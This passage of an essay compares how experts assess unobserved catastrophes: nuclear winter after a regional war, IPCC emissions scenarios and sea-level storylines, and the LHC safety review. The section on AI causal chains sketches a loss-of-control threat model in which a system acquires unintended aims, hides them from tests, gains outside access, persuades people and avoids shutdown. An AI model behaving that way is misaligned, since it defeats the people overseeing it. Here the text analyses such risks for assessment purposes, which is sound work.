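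The 2017 plume contained about 6,000 tonnes of soot, less than a thousandth of what a regional war would produce by the higher estimates. This difference in scale is less worrying than the one between Cowboy's charges and a bomb, because each parcel of sooty air heats up and rises by the same physics in a plume of either size. The fires showed that smoke already at 12 kilometres will climb, but not how often smoke from a burning city would reach that height.

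### Los Alamos and Rutgers on a regional war

The two groups disagree on this question. One is centred on Robock at Rutgers University and Toon at the University of Colorado. The other works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Both have studied a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

In two 2007 papers, the Rutgers group assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres of a crowded city, its figure for the area burned in Hiroshima, and that the fires would consume everything flammable there. It estimated the fuel from the number of inhabitants and assumed that rain would remove 20% of the soot as it rose, leaving about 5 million tonnes. In the group's climate model, that much soot in the upper atmosphere cooled the Earth by 1.25°C on average, and the effect lasted about a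 decade.

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos replaced the assumptions about fire with a simulation. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), they modelled a fireball and the spread of flames through buildings and vegetation, using part of suburban Atlanta as the target. When they ran a global climate model with the Rutgers group's 5 million tonnes of soot, they got much the same cooling as Rutgers had. With the soot from their own simulated fires, the model produced little cooling and no nuclear winter.

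So the two groups agree about step 6, and their dispute is over the fires. Breaking the gap into factors shows where it arises.

| | Rutgers | Los Alamos | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soot produced (million tonnes) | about 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Share that gets high enough to last | 80% | about 5% | about 15 |
| Soot that lasts (million tonnes) | 5 | about 0.2 | about 25 |

The estimates of how much soot the fires make differ by no more than a factor of two, and any such estimate might be wrong by that much. Nearly all the remaining difference comes from *s*, the share of the soot that rises above the weather.

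In a 2019 reply, the Rutgers group objected that an American suburb contains far less fuel than the centre of an Indian or Pakistani city, and that the simulation ended after 40 minutes, whereas city fires can burn for hours. It also objected that the fire model left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses in a rising plume. The Los Alamos group ran further simulations with much denser fuel and still found too little soot at high altitude to cause a nuclear winter. It argued that tightly packed fuel may burn slowly for lack of air. It also thought the Rutgers group had assumed rather than shown that every bomb would start a firestorm and that the firestorm would carry up nearly all the soot.

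Each side has some historical support. The Hiroshima bomb started a firestorm, while the more powerful Nagasaki bomb burned a much smaller area, partly because hills shielded much of the city.

Other researchers have since examined both main objections. A team at Lawrence Livermore, the other American weapons design laboratory, simulated the same war with different amounts of fuel (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020, in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*). With the amount of fuel typical of suburbs, the smoke stayed low and rain removed most of it within weeks. With the amounts that the Rutgers group assumed for crowded cities, the smoke reached the stratosphere and lasted for several years, though not as long as Rutgers had calculated. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps addressed the objection about moisture in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm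 Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* (2022). They found that the plumes need the heat released by condensing water vapor to rise that high, so a model that omits condensation will keep smoke too low.

These results support the Rutgers position on what a fire in a dense city would do if all the city's fuel burned quickly. They do not show that the fuel is there, that it would burn that way, or that planners would target city centres. The disagreement has narrowed to measurable quantities, starting with how much flammable material a district of Lahore or Mumbai contains.

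Estimates for later steps in the chain depend on the answer. Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues calculated in 2022 that 5 million tonnes of soot would reduce the world's production of food calories by about 7% over the first five years, and that a war between the United States and Russia, producing 150 million tonnes, could starve more than 5 billion people. Their highest death tolls assume that international food trade stops. If Los Alamos is right about the plumes, the 7% figure would still hold for 5 million tonnes of soot, but it would take a much larger war than the one described to produce that much. Pugwash's *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026) reports that Robock nonetheless said even a war between India and Pakistan could change the climate more than anything in recorded history.

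Toon is more guarded in his abstract for an October 2026 lecture at Stanford, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). He writes that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to all of humanity. Explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, a number he considers fairly easy to compute. The environmental effects and collapse of society could kill perhaps ten times as many, but he says that number is hard to predict.

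### The National Academies' study of 2025

In its first phase, the National Academies' committee used classified information to examine computer models of the particles that nuclear explosions and their fires would release. In its second phase, it reviewed the unclassified science on every stage of the causal chain.

It began with the wars themselves. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer exist in such numbers, and some had assumed that a country would fire everything it had. The committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling:

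- 2,000 warheads in a large exchange between major powers
- 400 warheads in a moderate one
- 150 warheads between regional powers
- a single detonation

Each scenario assumes that a country would use about half its stockpile and keep the rest to deter others, as studies in 1975 and 1985 had done. All the explosions occur in the northern hemisphere, but they could happen at any time of year. The committee expected military planners to choose more targets outside cities than inside them, whereas most studies of the oceans' response had looked only at wars that escalated to attacks on crowded cities. Given what TTAPS found, the choice of targets could affect the amount of smoke more than the number of warheads does.

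The committee then judged how much scientists know about each stage. It called their ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust". It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in the effects on ecosystem services, economies and societies.

Fires are hard to model, partly because researchers have mapped fuel much better for forests than for cities. Buildings and their contents have changed since the 1940s, so the fires of that decade may be poor analogues. A blast wave can blow out flames, but it also leaves rubble that smoulders and later ignites. Little is known about how rubble burns compared with a standing building, and nobody knows what firefighters could do after a nuclear explosion. The committee considered models of rising plumes largely adequate, but they need the heat of the fire as an input, which fire models often estimate poorly. It wrote that,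 for these reasons, reasonable assumptions can lead to "vastly different outcomes for the same scenario".

The later stages have fewer models. Ecologists have spent decades studying slow warming but have few tools for studying sudden cooling, and they cannot predict its effects just by reversing the results for warming. Forests in cold regions would probably grow less, but some dry regions might become more productive because cooler soil loses less water. Most ozone estimates assume that the smoke is pure soot, but the organic compounds in real smoke could increase ozone loss in the lower stratosphere. A similar omission misled the ozone panels, whose models left out reactions on particles.

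The first and last steps in the chain, the conduct of the war and society's response, depend on human decisions. The National Academies call it a paradox that policymakers most need answers about the subjects with the greatest uncertainty.

The committee did no modelling of its own and did not connect any of its four scenarios to an outcome. It did not estimate the cooling that 150 warheads would cause, or decide between the Los Alamos and Rutgers results. It also did not rank its recommendations by importance, and fallout was outside its assignment. Yet its chapter on ecosystems states that even a regional exchange would cause substantial drops in temperature. This would happen only if enough smoke reached the stratosphere, which the chapter on plumes treats as difficult to predict. The statement is best read as a report of what existing simulations show when they assume the soot is already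 there, but a reader who saw only the ecosystems chapter could easily take it for the committee's own conclusion.

This restraint may frustrate a government that wanted a number, but it followed from the committee's overarching finding that researchers had done too little modelling, with too little coordination and testing. The committee therefore called for a set of model intercomparison projects, in which several teams run different models on the same problem. Climate scientists began running such projects when their early models gave very different results, and have since organised more than 30.

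The committee proposed assessing each step of the causal chain in turn. Military specialists would supply plausible war scenarios. Fire scientists would estimate what would burn and pass on the lowest and highest emissions they consider credible. Plume modellers would all start from those figures and pass their own bounds to the climate modellers, and the process would continue through crops and food trade. Because everyone at a given stage receives the same inputs, any difference in their results must come from that stage. The comparison of aerosol injection models used the same method when it gave each model the same particles. The committee also wanted climate models run many times across the full range of each smoke property, to see which conclusions hold throughout.

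Fixed inputs show where the uncertainty comes from but do not reduce it. Someone still has to recombine the stages, and multiplying five upper bounds will create the one-in-8,500 problem described above.

### The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war

The United Nations last studied the subject in 1988. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly created an independent panel to study it again, with terms of reference set out in *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024). The panel is to examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war locally, regionally and worldwide, over periods from days to decades. Its remit includes radiation, which the National Academies' committee did not cover. The panel may review existing studies and commission new ones, including models. The resolution does not require the panel to estimate how likely a war is, so it can limit itself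 to what would follow if one happened.

Ireland and New Zealand proposed the resolution. According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour. The remaining nuclear-armed states, including the United States, India and Pakistan, abstained.

The Secretary-General appointed the panel's 21 unpaid members in July 2025 to serve as individuals rather than as representatives of states. They include specialists in radiation, the atmosphere, farming, medicine and supply chains, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*. Two members have ties to opposite sides of the dispute over regional war. Manvendra Dubey is a senior scientist at Los Alamos, and Georgiy Stenchikov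 co-authored one of the Rutgers group's 2007 papers. Another member, Zhao Wuwen, works at the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons.

Ana María Cetto, the Mexican physicist who chairs the panel, described the start of its work to a General Assembly committee (Cetto 2025, *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*). The vice-chair is Andrew Haines, a British professor of public health. Three working groups divide up the causal chain. The first covers explosions, fires, radiation and climate, the second the direct effects on people, farming and ecosystems, and the third the resulting effects on economies, infrastructure and government. A scientific secretary is responsible for keeping their methods consistent. This matters because the second and third groups need the first group's ranges, and it is much easier to pass along a single figure.

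The panel consulted outside experts and interested groups, including at UN headquarters in April 2026, and had a session scheduled in Geneva for that September. In November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's assessment as still in progress. The General Assembly is to consider the final report in 2027.

Some of the panel's supporters already know what they want from it. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, told the April meeting that it was not enough to repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won, and that "we must explain why". Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) records that participants at the same meeting hoped the findings would help disarmament negotiations. The resolution requires the panel to work free from political influence and to rely on peer review, but governments that voted against the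 resolution could still use such remarks to dismiss an alarming report. That will be harder if the panel says plainly that the amount of soot from a regional war remains in dispute.

The report will test premise 3 unusually directly. A panel with no observational record of nuclear winter will present a causal chain to governments, several of which have strong reasons to dislike the conclusion. If those governments dispute particular steps rather than reject the whole exercise, the causal chain will have given the panel some of the authority that, according to the objection, only measurements can provide.

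### Using causal chains for AI

An AI panel could break a feared loss of control into steps in the same way. For example:

1. Developers build a system capable of catastrophic harm.
2. It acquires aims that they did not intend.
3. Their tests fail to reveal those aims.
4. They give it access to computers, money or people outside the laboratory.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

Here the factors are probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. As with soot, writing down the factors lets two people who put the overall risk at 1% and 50% find the step they disagree about. It also lets researchers test some steps separately, such as step 3 with a planted aim.

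Stated ranges would also prevent false precision. Suppose a panel put each of five steps at 50% and thought each figure could be off by a factor of two. The product is about 3%, but it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. If the panel published only the 3%, it would hide how wide that range is.

Errors in such a chain are also likely to be correlated. If a system turned out to be much more capable than expected, it might be better at hiding its aims, persuading people to give it access and avoiding shutdown. It would then be wrong to use the smaller figure, which assumes independent errors, just as it is when denser fuel raises several factors of a fire at once.

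The larger difficulty is that AI researchers have no equivalent of the known physics that governs most links between a nuclear war and the harvest, just as they have no equivalent of the elastic limit in decoupling. The amount of fuel limits how much soot a fire can make. Sunlight heats soot over Canada just as it would over Pakistan, so researchers could use observations of a 2017 forest fire to correct a calculation about a war. The National Academies found the nuclear winter chain weakest where it depends on human choices, and almost every step in the AI chain depends either on human choices or on the behaviour of a system that does not exist yet.

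Smoke in the stratosphere is also essentially the only way for a nuclear war to cause a nuclear winter, so an estimate for that one route covers most of the risk. An AI disaster could happen in several ways, including some that nobody has listed, a problem Weinberg raised about reactor accidents. If the probabilities of the steps in one chain multiply to a low number, that number limits only the risk from that chain, and a panel would have to say so when reporting it.

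An AI panel could easily copy one step from the dispute over regional nuclear war. The Los Alamos group ran its climate model with its opponents' soot estimate as well as its own, and found that the two sides agreed about everything after the fires. Specialists who disagree about AI could likewise each estimate the later steps using the other's assumptions about the earlier ones. If their answers matched, the panel would know to look first for evidence about the earlier steps.

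## IPCC scenarios: conditional answers about futures nobody has observed

The nuclear winter chain starts with how governments would fight a war, which no physical theory can predict. Climate projections have the same difficulty at the start, because future warming depends on how much coal, oil and gas people burn. The IPCC handles this by using scenarios to describe what people might do and climate models to calculate how the atmosphere and oceans would respond. The result is a projection of how much the Earth will probably warm if emissions follow a given path.

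### From a storyline to a temperature

The calculation has four steps.

1. Researchers write a storyline about population, economic growth, technology and politics. The five standard storylines are called Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs).
2. Integrated assessment models, which simulate energy, the economy and land use, turn the storyline into yearly emissions.
3. Carbon-cycle models work out how much of the gas stays in the air. Land and oceans have absorbed about 56% of human carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions over the past six decades.
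4. Climate models calculate the warming from the "radiative forcing", the change in the Earth's energy balance that the gases cause, in watts per square metre.

A scenario's name combines its storyline and its forcing. SSP5-8.5, for example, follows the fifth storyline and reaches a forcing of about 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100.

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science used five scenarios. The table shows the highest and the lowest at each of the four steps. The warming ranges come from *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues), and the emissions for 2100 come from *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

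| Step | High pathway (SSP5-8.5) | Low pathway (SSP1-1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Storyline | Fast growth powered by fossil fuels | Sustainable development with strict climate policy |
| CO₂ emissions | Roughly double by 2050; 126 billion tonnes a year in 2100 | Net zero around 2050; 14 billion tonnes a year removed in 2100 |
| CO₂ in the air in 2100 (410 parts per million in 2019) | about 1,135 | about 390 |
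| Radiative forcing in 2100 | about 8.5 | about 1.9 |
| Warming by 2081–2100, relative to 1850–1900 | 3.3–5.7°C | 1.0–1.8°C |

Warming can be roughly estimated from forcing. Doubling the CO₂ in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, and the IPCC's best estimate is that this would eventually warm the Earth by 3°C, a figure called the climate sensitivity. If warming is proportional to forcing, the low pathway's 1.9 watts gives about 1.5°C, which is within the range for that pathway. The high pathway's 8.5 watts gives 6.5°C, which is above its range because the oceans take centuries to warm fully and would still be warming in 2100.

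### Which half scientists can test

Scientists can test the climate models by running them over the past. Allan and colleagues report that the average of the latest models stays within 0.2°C of the observed global temperature for most of the period since 1850. Individual models are less accurate, and some warm too much or too little. The latest models also had a higher average climate sensitivity than the IPCC's best estimate, largely because clouds amplified warming more strongly in them than in earlier models.

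The IPCC therefore combined the models' temperature projections, for the first time, with observed warming and a separate assessment of climate sensitivity, which drew on several kinds of evidence, including ancient climates. The Goddard team had done something similar with ozone when it discarded model runs that did not match gas measurements. The extra evidence also narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C in the previous report to 2.5–4°C.

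Nobody can test a storyline about the year 2100 in this way, and the IPCC does not try to. According to Allan and colleagues, the feasibility or likelihood of individual scenarios is "not part of the assessment".

A scenario's storyline and its temperature result can stay separate because the warming effect of emissions doesn't depend on the politics behind them. CO₂ spreads around the world, so a tonne has much the same effect on global temperature wherever it comes from. Different storylines can also lead to the same emissions. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes how modellers reached similarly high emissions from a world of fast growth and from one of nationalism and regional conflict. A government that finds one story absurd can still use the temperature result if it thinks the emissions are possible.

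### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC expresses uncertainty on two scales. One of them, confidence, has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors judge confidence by the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and by how far the studies agree. For example, they found only limited evidence, with medium agreement, that humans had contributed to the loss of ice from Antarctica.

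A footnote to the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* defines each likelihood term as a range of probabilities. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. "About as likely as not" means between 33% and 66%.

The IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales can both apply to a single finding. The IPCC judges that climate sensitivity is very likely between 2°C and 5°C, with high confidence in the lower bound but only medium confidence in the upper. The evidence is weaker for the upper bound, which a government needs in order to judge how bad warming could get.

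Each warming range in the table is a "very likely" range, meaning it has about a 90% chance of containing the true value if the world follows the corresponding pathway. The ranges don't indicate how likely the world is to follow any of the pathways.

An AI panel could adopt the confidence scale without much change, because the scale requires no frequencies. Even for a system nobody has built, the panel could report that studies agree on a mechanism but that the evidence is limited. It would seldom have grounds to assign a likelihood. Judgments of agreement also depend on which studies the assessors read. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) notes that the number of studies cited in IPCC reports was equal to 60% of the indexed climate literature in the first assessment, but only about 15% in the sixth. Part of the decline may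 reflect a preference for better studies.

### The dispute over giving scenarios probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios, produced with six models, and assigned no probabilities to them. Its next assessment used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected that policymakers could not use such a range without knowing how likely its parts were. He argued that governments weigh the cost of a policy against the chance of the harm it prevents, and that if specialists refused to estimate that chance, people who knew less would do it.

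Schneider also thought that leaving out probabilities would lead many readers to treat every scenario as equally likely. Suppose one of five scenarios passes a dangerous threshold. A reader who weights them equally will put the risk at 20%. If modellers then publish five more scenarios, all below the threshold, the same reader will put the risk at 10%, although nothing about the world has changed.

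Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), two of the scenarios' main developers, replied in the same journal two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they argued that researchers should study all the possible outcomes rather than guess which was most likely. They said probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but society's future happens only once. Population, technology and policy also influence one another, so nobody can estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them. The two feared that made-up probabilities would hide the uncertainty.

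This repeats the disagreement between Knight and the Bayesians about whether a probability requires a group of similar cases. But scenarios raise a further difficulty, because their readers help determine which one comes true. Grübler and Nakicenovic's approach suits a government choosing an emissions policy, which needs to know what will follow from each option much more than it needs an outside estimate of how likely it is to choose one of them. Schneider's approach suits a city planning a sea wall, because the city has almost no influence on global emissions and has to prepare for whatever other people do.

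One compromise is to give probabilities only for the climate's response. For example, *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (Schneider and Mastrandrea, 2005) compared pathways by how likely each was to cause dangerous warming. Another compromise is to look for policies that perform acceptably in every scenario, which avoids having to rank the scenarios.

Sarofim and colleagues later estimated probabilities for emissions. They took 10,000 projections built from specialists' judgments about population, growth and emissions, and ran each through a simple climate model with 1,001 different settings. Their median estimate of warming in 2100 was 2.8°C. They put the chance that forcing would exceed 8.5 watts per square metre at about 0.5% in 2100, rising to 7% in 2150.

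The chance of exceeding SSP5-8.5's emissions was much lower, at 0.03%. The two figures differ about eighteenfold because warming can cause natural processes to release extra CO₂ and methane, so forcing can become very high even when emissions do not. Leaving out a source of uncertainty often makes an extreme outcome look less likely than it is.

### How RCP8.5 became a forecast

SSP5-8.5 replaced the earlier scenario RCP8.5, whose history supports Schneider's warning about what readers do when scenarios come without probabilities. Researchers published RCP8.5 in 2011, after a decade in which global emissions grew by about 30%. It assumed that CO₂ emissions would triple by 2100 and coal use would grow fivefold. According to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026), the scenario's developers chose it to represent the high end of scenarios without new climate policy, at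 around the 90th percentile.

Many people nevertheless treated it as "business as usual", the expected result of doing nothing. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that complaints about this misreading were reasonable.

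About a tenth of the published scenarios were above the 90th percentile. That doesn't imply a 10% chance of higher emissions because, as Sarofim and colleagues point out, nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely. Reading the percentile as a probability is the same error as weighting five scenarios equally.

Criticism grew as coal use levelled off. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario, which included turning coal into vehicle fuel once oil ran short. In a 2020 *Nature* article, Hausfather and Glen Peters urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. In its 2021 report, the IPCC called the likelihood of such high-emissions scenarios low, although it said in the summary that the report did not assess scenario likelihoods.

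Van Vuuren and colleagues, who design the scenarios for the next round of climate models, formally retired the scenario in April 2026, writing that emissions at the level of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". They cited cheaper renewable energy, the growth of climate policy and recent emission trends. The following month President Trump posted that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, called the claim false. The IPCC had made no such admission, and the scenarios come from a research project that it does not run.

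Retiring the scenario did not show that the climate models were wrong. The models estimate how much the Earth would warm if emissions reached a given level, and those estimates do not depend on how likely that level is. Sarofim and colleagues think high-forcing runs remain useful for estimating damage at each degree of warming and for studying conditions after 2100. But a reader who had taken the scenario as a forecast could reasonably feel misled when scientists called it implausible.

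It is also hard to say how much the retirement reflects progress. Hausfather and colleagues compare projected warming by 2100 under today's policies, about 2.8°C, with the average of older scenarios that assumed no climate policy, about 3.5°C. This suggests that policy and technology have reduced projected warming by about 0.7°C. Using RCP8.5 as the baseline would put the reduction at 1.7°C, but the world was probably never heading for that much warming.

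### The high end of the new scenarios

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) organises the shared experiments that IPCC projections rely on. Its seventh round, CMIP7, has seven scenarios, which will inform the IPCC's next assessment. The developers released the final emissions data on 1 September 2026. The full climate models are still running, so *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) uses a simple climate model to estimate the warming. It runs the top scenario from each of the last four generations through the same model.

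| Highest scenario | IPCC assessment | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2007 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.1) |
| RCP8.5 | 2013 | 4.9°C (3.7–6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2021 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| CMIP7 High | next | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |

In the new High scenario, governments abandon their climate policies, international cooperation breaks down, and clean technology spreads more slowly. Annual CO₂ emissions reach 55 billion tonnes in 2100, less than half the level in SSP5-8.5. A Medium scenario, which keeps 2025 policies in place, leads to 2.9°C of warming. The low end of the range has moved up slightly because the developers consider warming past 1.5°C unavoidable, at least for a while.

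The developers named the scenarios after their emissions and dropped the no-policy baseline to guard against another misreading. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that High is not "business as usual" and that Medium is not a most likely case. They also warn that the future could fall outside the set. Every scenario leaves out the damage that climate change itself would do to economies and farming.

The scenario designers still decline to give probabilities because, they say, the necessary judgments are not widely shared. Yet they define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood" and designed High to be as high as plausible, which is already a judgment about probability, though without a number. *The apocalypse machine rolls on*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, complains that nobody formally tested the top scenario's plausibility.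 In *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, the clean-energy commentator Michael Liebreich welcomes the change but considers even the new High too high to be truly plausible.

The developers reply that plausibility is subjective, and they put their proposal through several rounds of review. But published probabilities would have made the disagreement much clearer. In the ensemble that Sarofim and colleagues used, the 95th percentile of CO₂ emissions in 2100 was about 73 billion tonnes. On those figures, emissions in 2100 have a more than 5% chance of exceeding those in the new High scenario, so High is hardly extreme. The specialists gave their judgments before the most recent falls in clean-energy costs and might choose lower numbers now, but critics would still have a specific estimate to dispute.

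A lower top scenario does not rule out severe warming either. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* (2026), an explainer from the scenario modellers' own consortium, says that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. Most of the new model runs will also calculate how much CO₂ stays in the air, whereas earlier rounds prescribed the concentrations. The warming ranges will therefore include the uncertainty that made Sarofim and colleagues' two probabilities differ so much. Warming would also continue after 2100, and according to Hausfather and colleagues, the High scenario would by 2150 roughly match the warming that RCP8.5 reached earlier.

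### Ice sheets: a mechanism the models could not handle

Sea-level projections show how the IPCC proceeds when the physics is uncertain too. Seas rise because water expands as it warms and because glaciers and ice sheets add water. Expansion is fairly easy to calculate, but the flow of ice sheets is not. In parts of Antarctica, floating ice shelves hold back glaciers, which can speed up if warm water destroys a shelf. Their retreat may then sustain itself where the ground beneath the ice lies below sea level and slopes down inland.

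Scientists had seen the start of this process in 2002, when the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up within weeks and the glaciers behind it accelerated. But the models available for the IPCC's 2007 report could not reproduce such behaviour, so the IPCC left future rapid changes in ice flow out of its projected sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. It included the extra flow observed between 1993 and 2003, and calculated that if this extra flow grew in proportion to warming, the upper ends of the scenario ranges would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres.

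The ozone modellers of 1985 had also chosen to leave out a reaction on surfaces. In both cases the omission was defensible but easy to miss. The 2007 report stated that its range did not include an upper bound, but a reader who saw only the headline figure could mistake 59 centimetres for one.

In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range and then described separately what might lie above it.

| | 2007 report | 2021 report |
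|---|---|---|
| Lowest scenario | 0.18–0.38 m | 0.28–0.55 m |
| Highest scenario | 0.26–0.59 m | 0.63–1.01 m |
| Rapid ice loss | Left out of the range | Approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 "cannot be ruled out" |

The two sets of figures are not fully comparable. The 2007 ranges cover 5 to 95% of model results for the 2090s, relative to 1980–1999. The 2021 ranges are for 2100, relative to 1995–2014, and are only "likely", so there is up to a one-in-three chance of an outcome outside them. Even so, the bottom of the 2021 range for the highest scenario is above the top of the 2007 range.

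The 2-metre figure depends on a storyline in the narrower sense, a physically consistent sequence of events that scientists describe without giving it a probability. In this storyline, ice shelves break up earlier than expected, ice sheets and tall ice cliffs become unstable around Antarctica, and Greenland loses ice faster than projected. Together, these changes could add more than a metre by 2100 under very high emissions. The IPCC has low confidence in the result because of "deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes".

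The IPCC calls such cases "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" and defines them as outcomes whose probability is low or not well known. The name is slightly misleading, because a planner who hears "low-likelihood" may assume that somebody has estimated the chance and found it small. Where the probability is unknown, a panel would do better to say so. Specialists can also give their own probabilities, as they have for ice loss.

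The retirement of SSP5-8.5 complicates the storyline, because the IPCC tied the 2-metre figure to that scenario. In its next report, the IPCC will have to work out what the same processes could do under lower emissions. The figure may fall, but not necessarily in proportion to emissions, because ice-sheet instability could also occur with less warming.

### Least drama or alarmism

The ice-sheet omission became evidence in a dispute about whether climate assessments are biased. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), the historian Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared past projections with later observations. They found that the IPCC had underestimated several important changes and overestimated less often. They suggested that scientists lean towards milder estimates because they value restraint and fear that sounding alarming would damage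 their credibility. Their cases included the West Antarctic ice sheet and ozone loss over the Arctic.

CEI made the opposite charge when the 2021 report appeared. In *IPCC Report Relies on RCP 8.5*, CEI senior fellow Marlo Lewis said the IPCC relied on inflated emissions scenarios and "overheated climate models". He noted that the IPCC considered the highest scenarios unlikely but kept using them.

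Both sides have some evidence, but for different parts of the calculation. CEI is right that scientists gave the highest emissions scenario too much prominence, although the scenario's developers had never presented it as a forecast. Its complaint about the models is weaker, because the IPCC adjusted its temperature projections before publication to account for models that projected too much warming. Brysse and colleagues have the better case on poorly observed processes, where authors left out what they could not calculate. An AI panel could make both kinds of error, giving too much prominence to a dramatic scenario of technical progress while leaving out any harm that nobody knows how to model.

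A panel that tried to correct for a general bias in either direction would therefore risk adjusting the wrong part. The IPCC's 2021 report took a better approach to sea level by presenting the well-supported range and the poorly understood process separately, with a confidence level for each.

### What an AI panel would lack

IPCC projections are a partial counterexample to premise 3, that only an observational record can give a panel authority. Nobody has observed a world with 1,135 parts per million of CO₂, or the sudden loss of the Antarctic ice shelves. Governments with opposed interests, including large oil producers, still approved the 2021 summary line by line. They accepted its conditional statements about such futures, such as the sentence on a 2-metre rise in sea level.

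But these statements depend on a model that scientists have checked against a long record, and there is no comparable model for AI. A panel could easily write scenarios of AI progress with different assumptions about computation, spending and regulation, but it would then need a tested method for estimating the probability or size of a catastrophe from those assumptions. No one has such a method, and there are no past catastrophes of this kind to test one against.

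AI also has no equivalent of radiative forcing. Every climate storyline affects global temperature mainly through that one quantity, so the IPCC can avoid judging politics. Training computation cannot serve the same purpose, because it is only a proxy for capability, and harm would also depend on who controls the systems and what safeguards are in place. An AI panel could not model the consequences separately from the scenario, because many of the human choices in the scenario would also determine the response.

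The ice-sheet storyline is the part of the IPCC's work closest to what an AI panel would have to do. It concerns a mechanism with few observations, and the IPCC reports it with low confidence and no probability. But the IPCC could present this worst case after two much more secure findings, that sea level is virtually certain to keep rising and that the rise is likely to fall within a given range. A panel on superintelligence would have a worst case but no likely range, and no government has yet had to decide whether to accept a worst case presented alone.

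## Bounding arguments and expert probabilities

A government told of a worst case will want to know how likely it is, or whether anyone can rule it out. Physicists tried to rule one out in 2008, when critics feared that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. Ice-sheet specialists, whose models could not reproduce a sudden collapse, used their own judgment to estimate probabilities. Ruling out a worst case requires a law of nature or a well-understood mechanism, while relying on expert probabilities requires some way to tell whose judgment is good.

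### Cosmic rays as a natural experiment

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. Before it started, critics worried that the collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary atoms into more strangelets. CERN commissioned a safety review from five physicists, four of them from its own theory division. The reviewers used Hut and Rees's argument that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, already cause similar collisions.

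*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates how many comparable collisions cosmic rays have already caused in nature. A cosmic-ray proton of 10¹⁷ electronvolts or more hits the atmosphere with at least the effective energy of an LHC collision. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of these protons arrive per square centimetre per second. Multiplying by the Earth's surface area and its age of 4.5 billion years gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions. About 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in the LHC's two main detectors combined, so the Earth has already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun has survived the equivalent of about a billion, and the stars of the visible universe together about 10³¹.

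By the rule of three, 100,000 harmless programmes on Earth would only bound the risk from another one at 3 in 100,000, which is little reassurance when the planet is at stake. Other stars provide far more trials. They also avoid most of the survivorship problem, because astronomers would notice if distant stars kept disappearing.

But a cosmic ray sends whatever it creates onwards at high speed, perhaps straight through the Earth, whereas a head-on collision at the LHC could create a black hole slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues argued first that, according to theory, tiny black holes would evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, though nobody has detected that radiation. They then argued that if the black holes didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, which would slow the ones made by cosmic rays until they stopped inside the Earth or the Sun. Billions would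 have accumulated there by now, with no visible effect.

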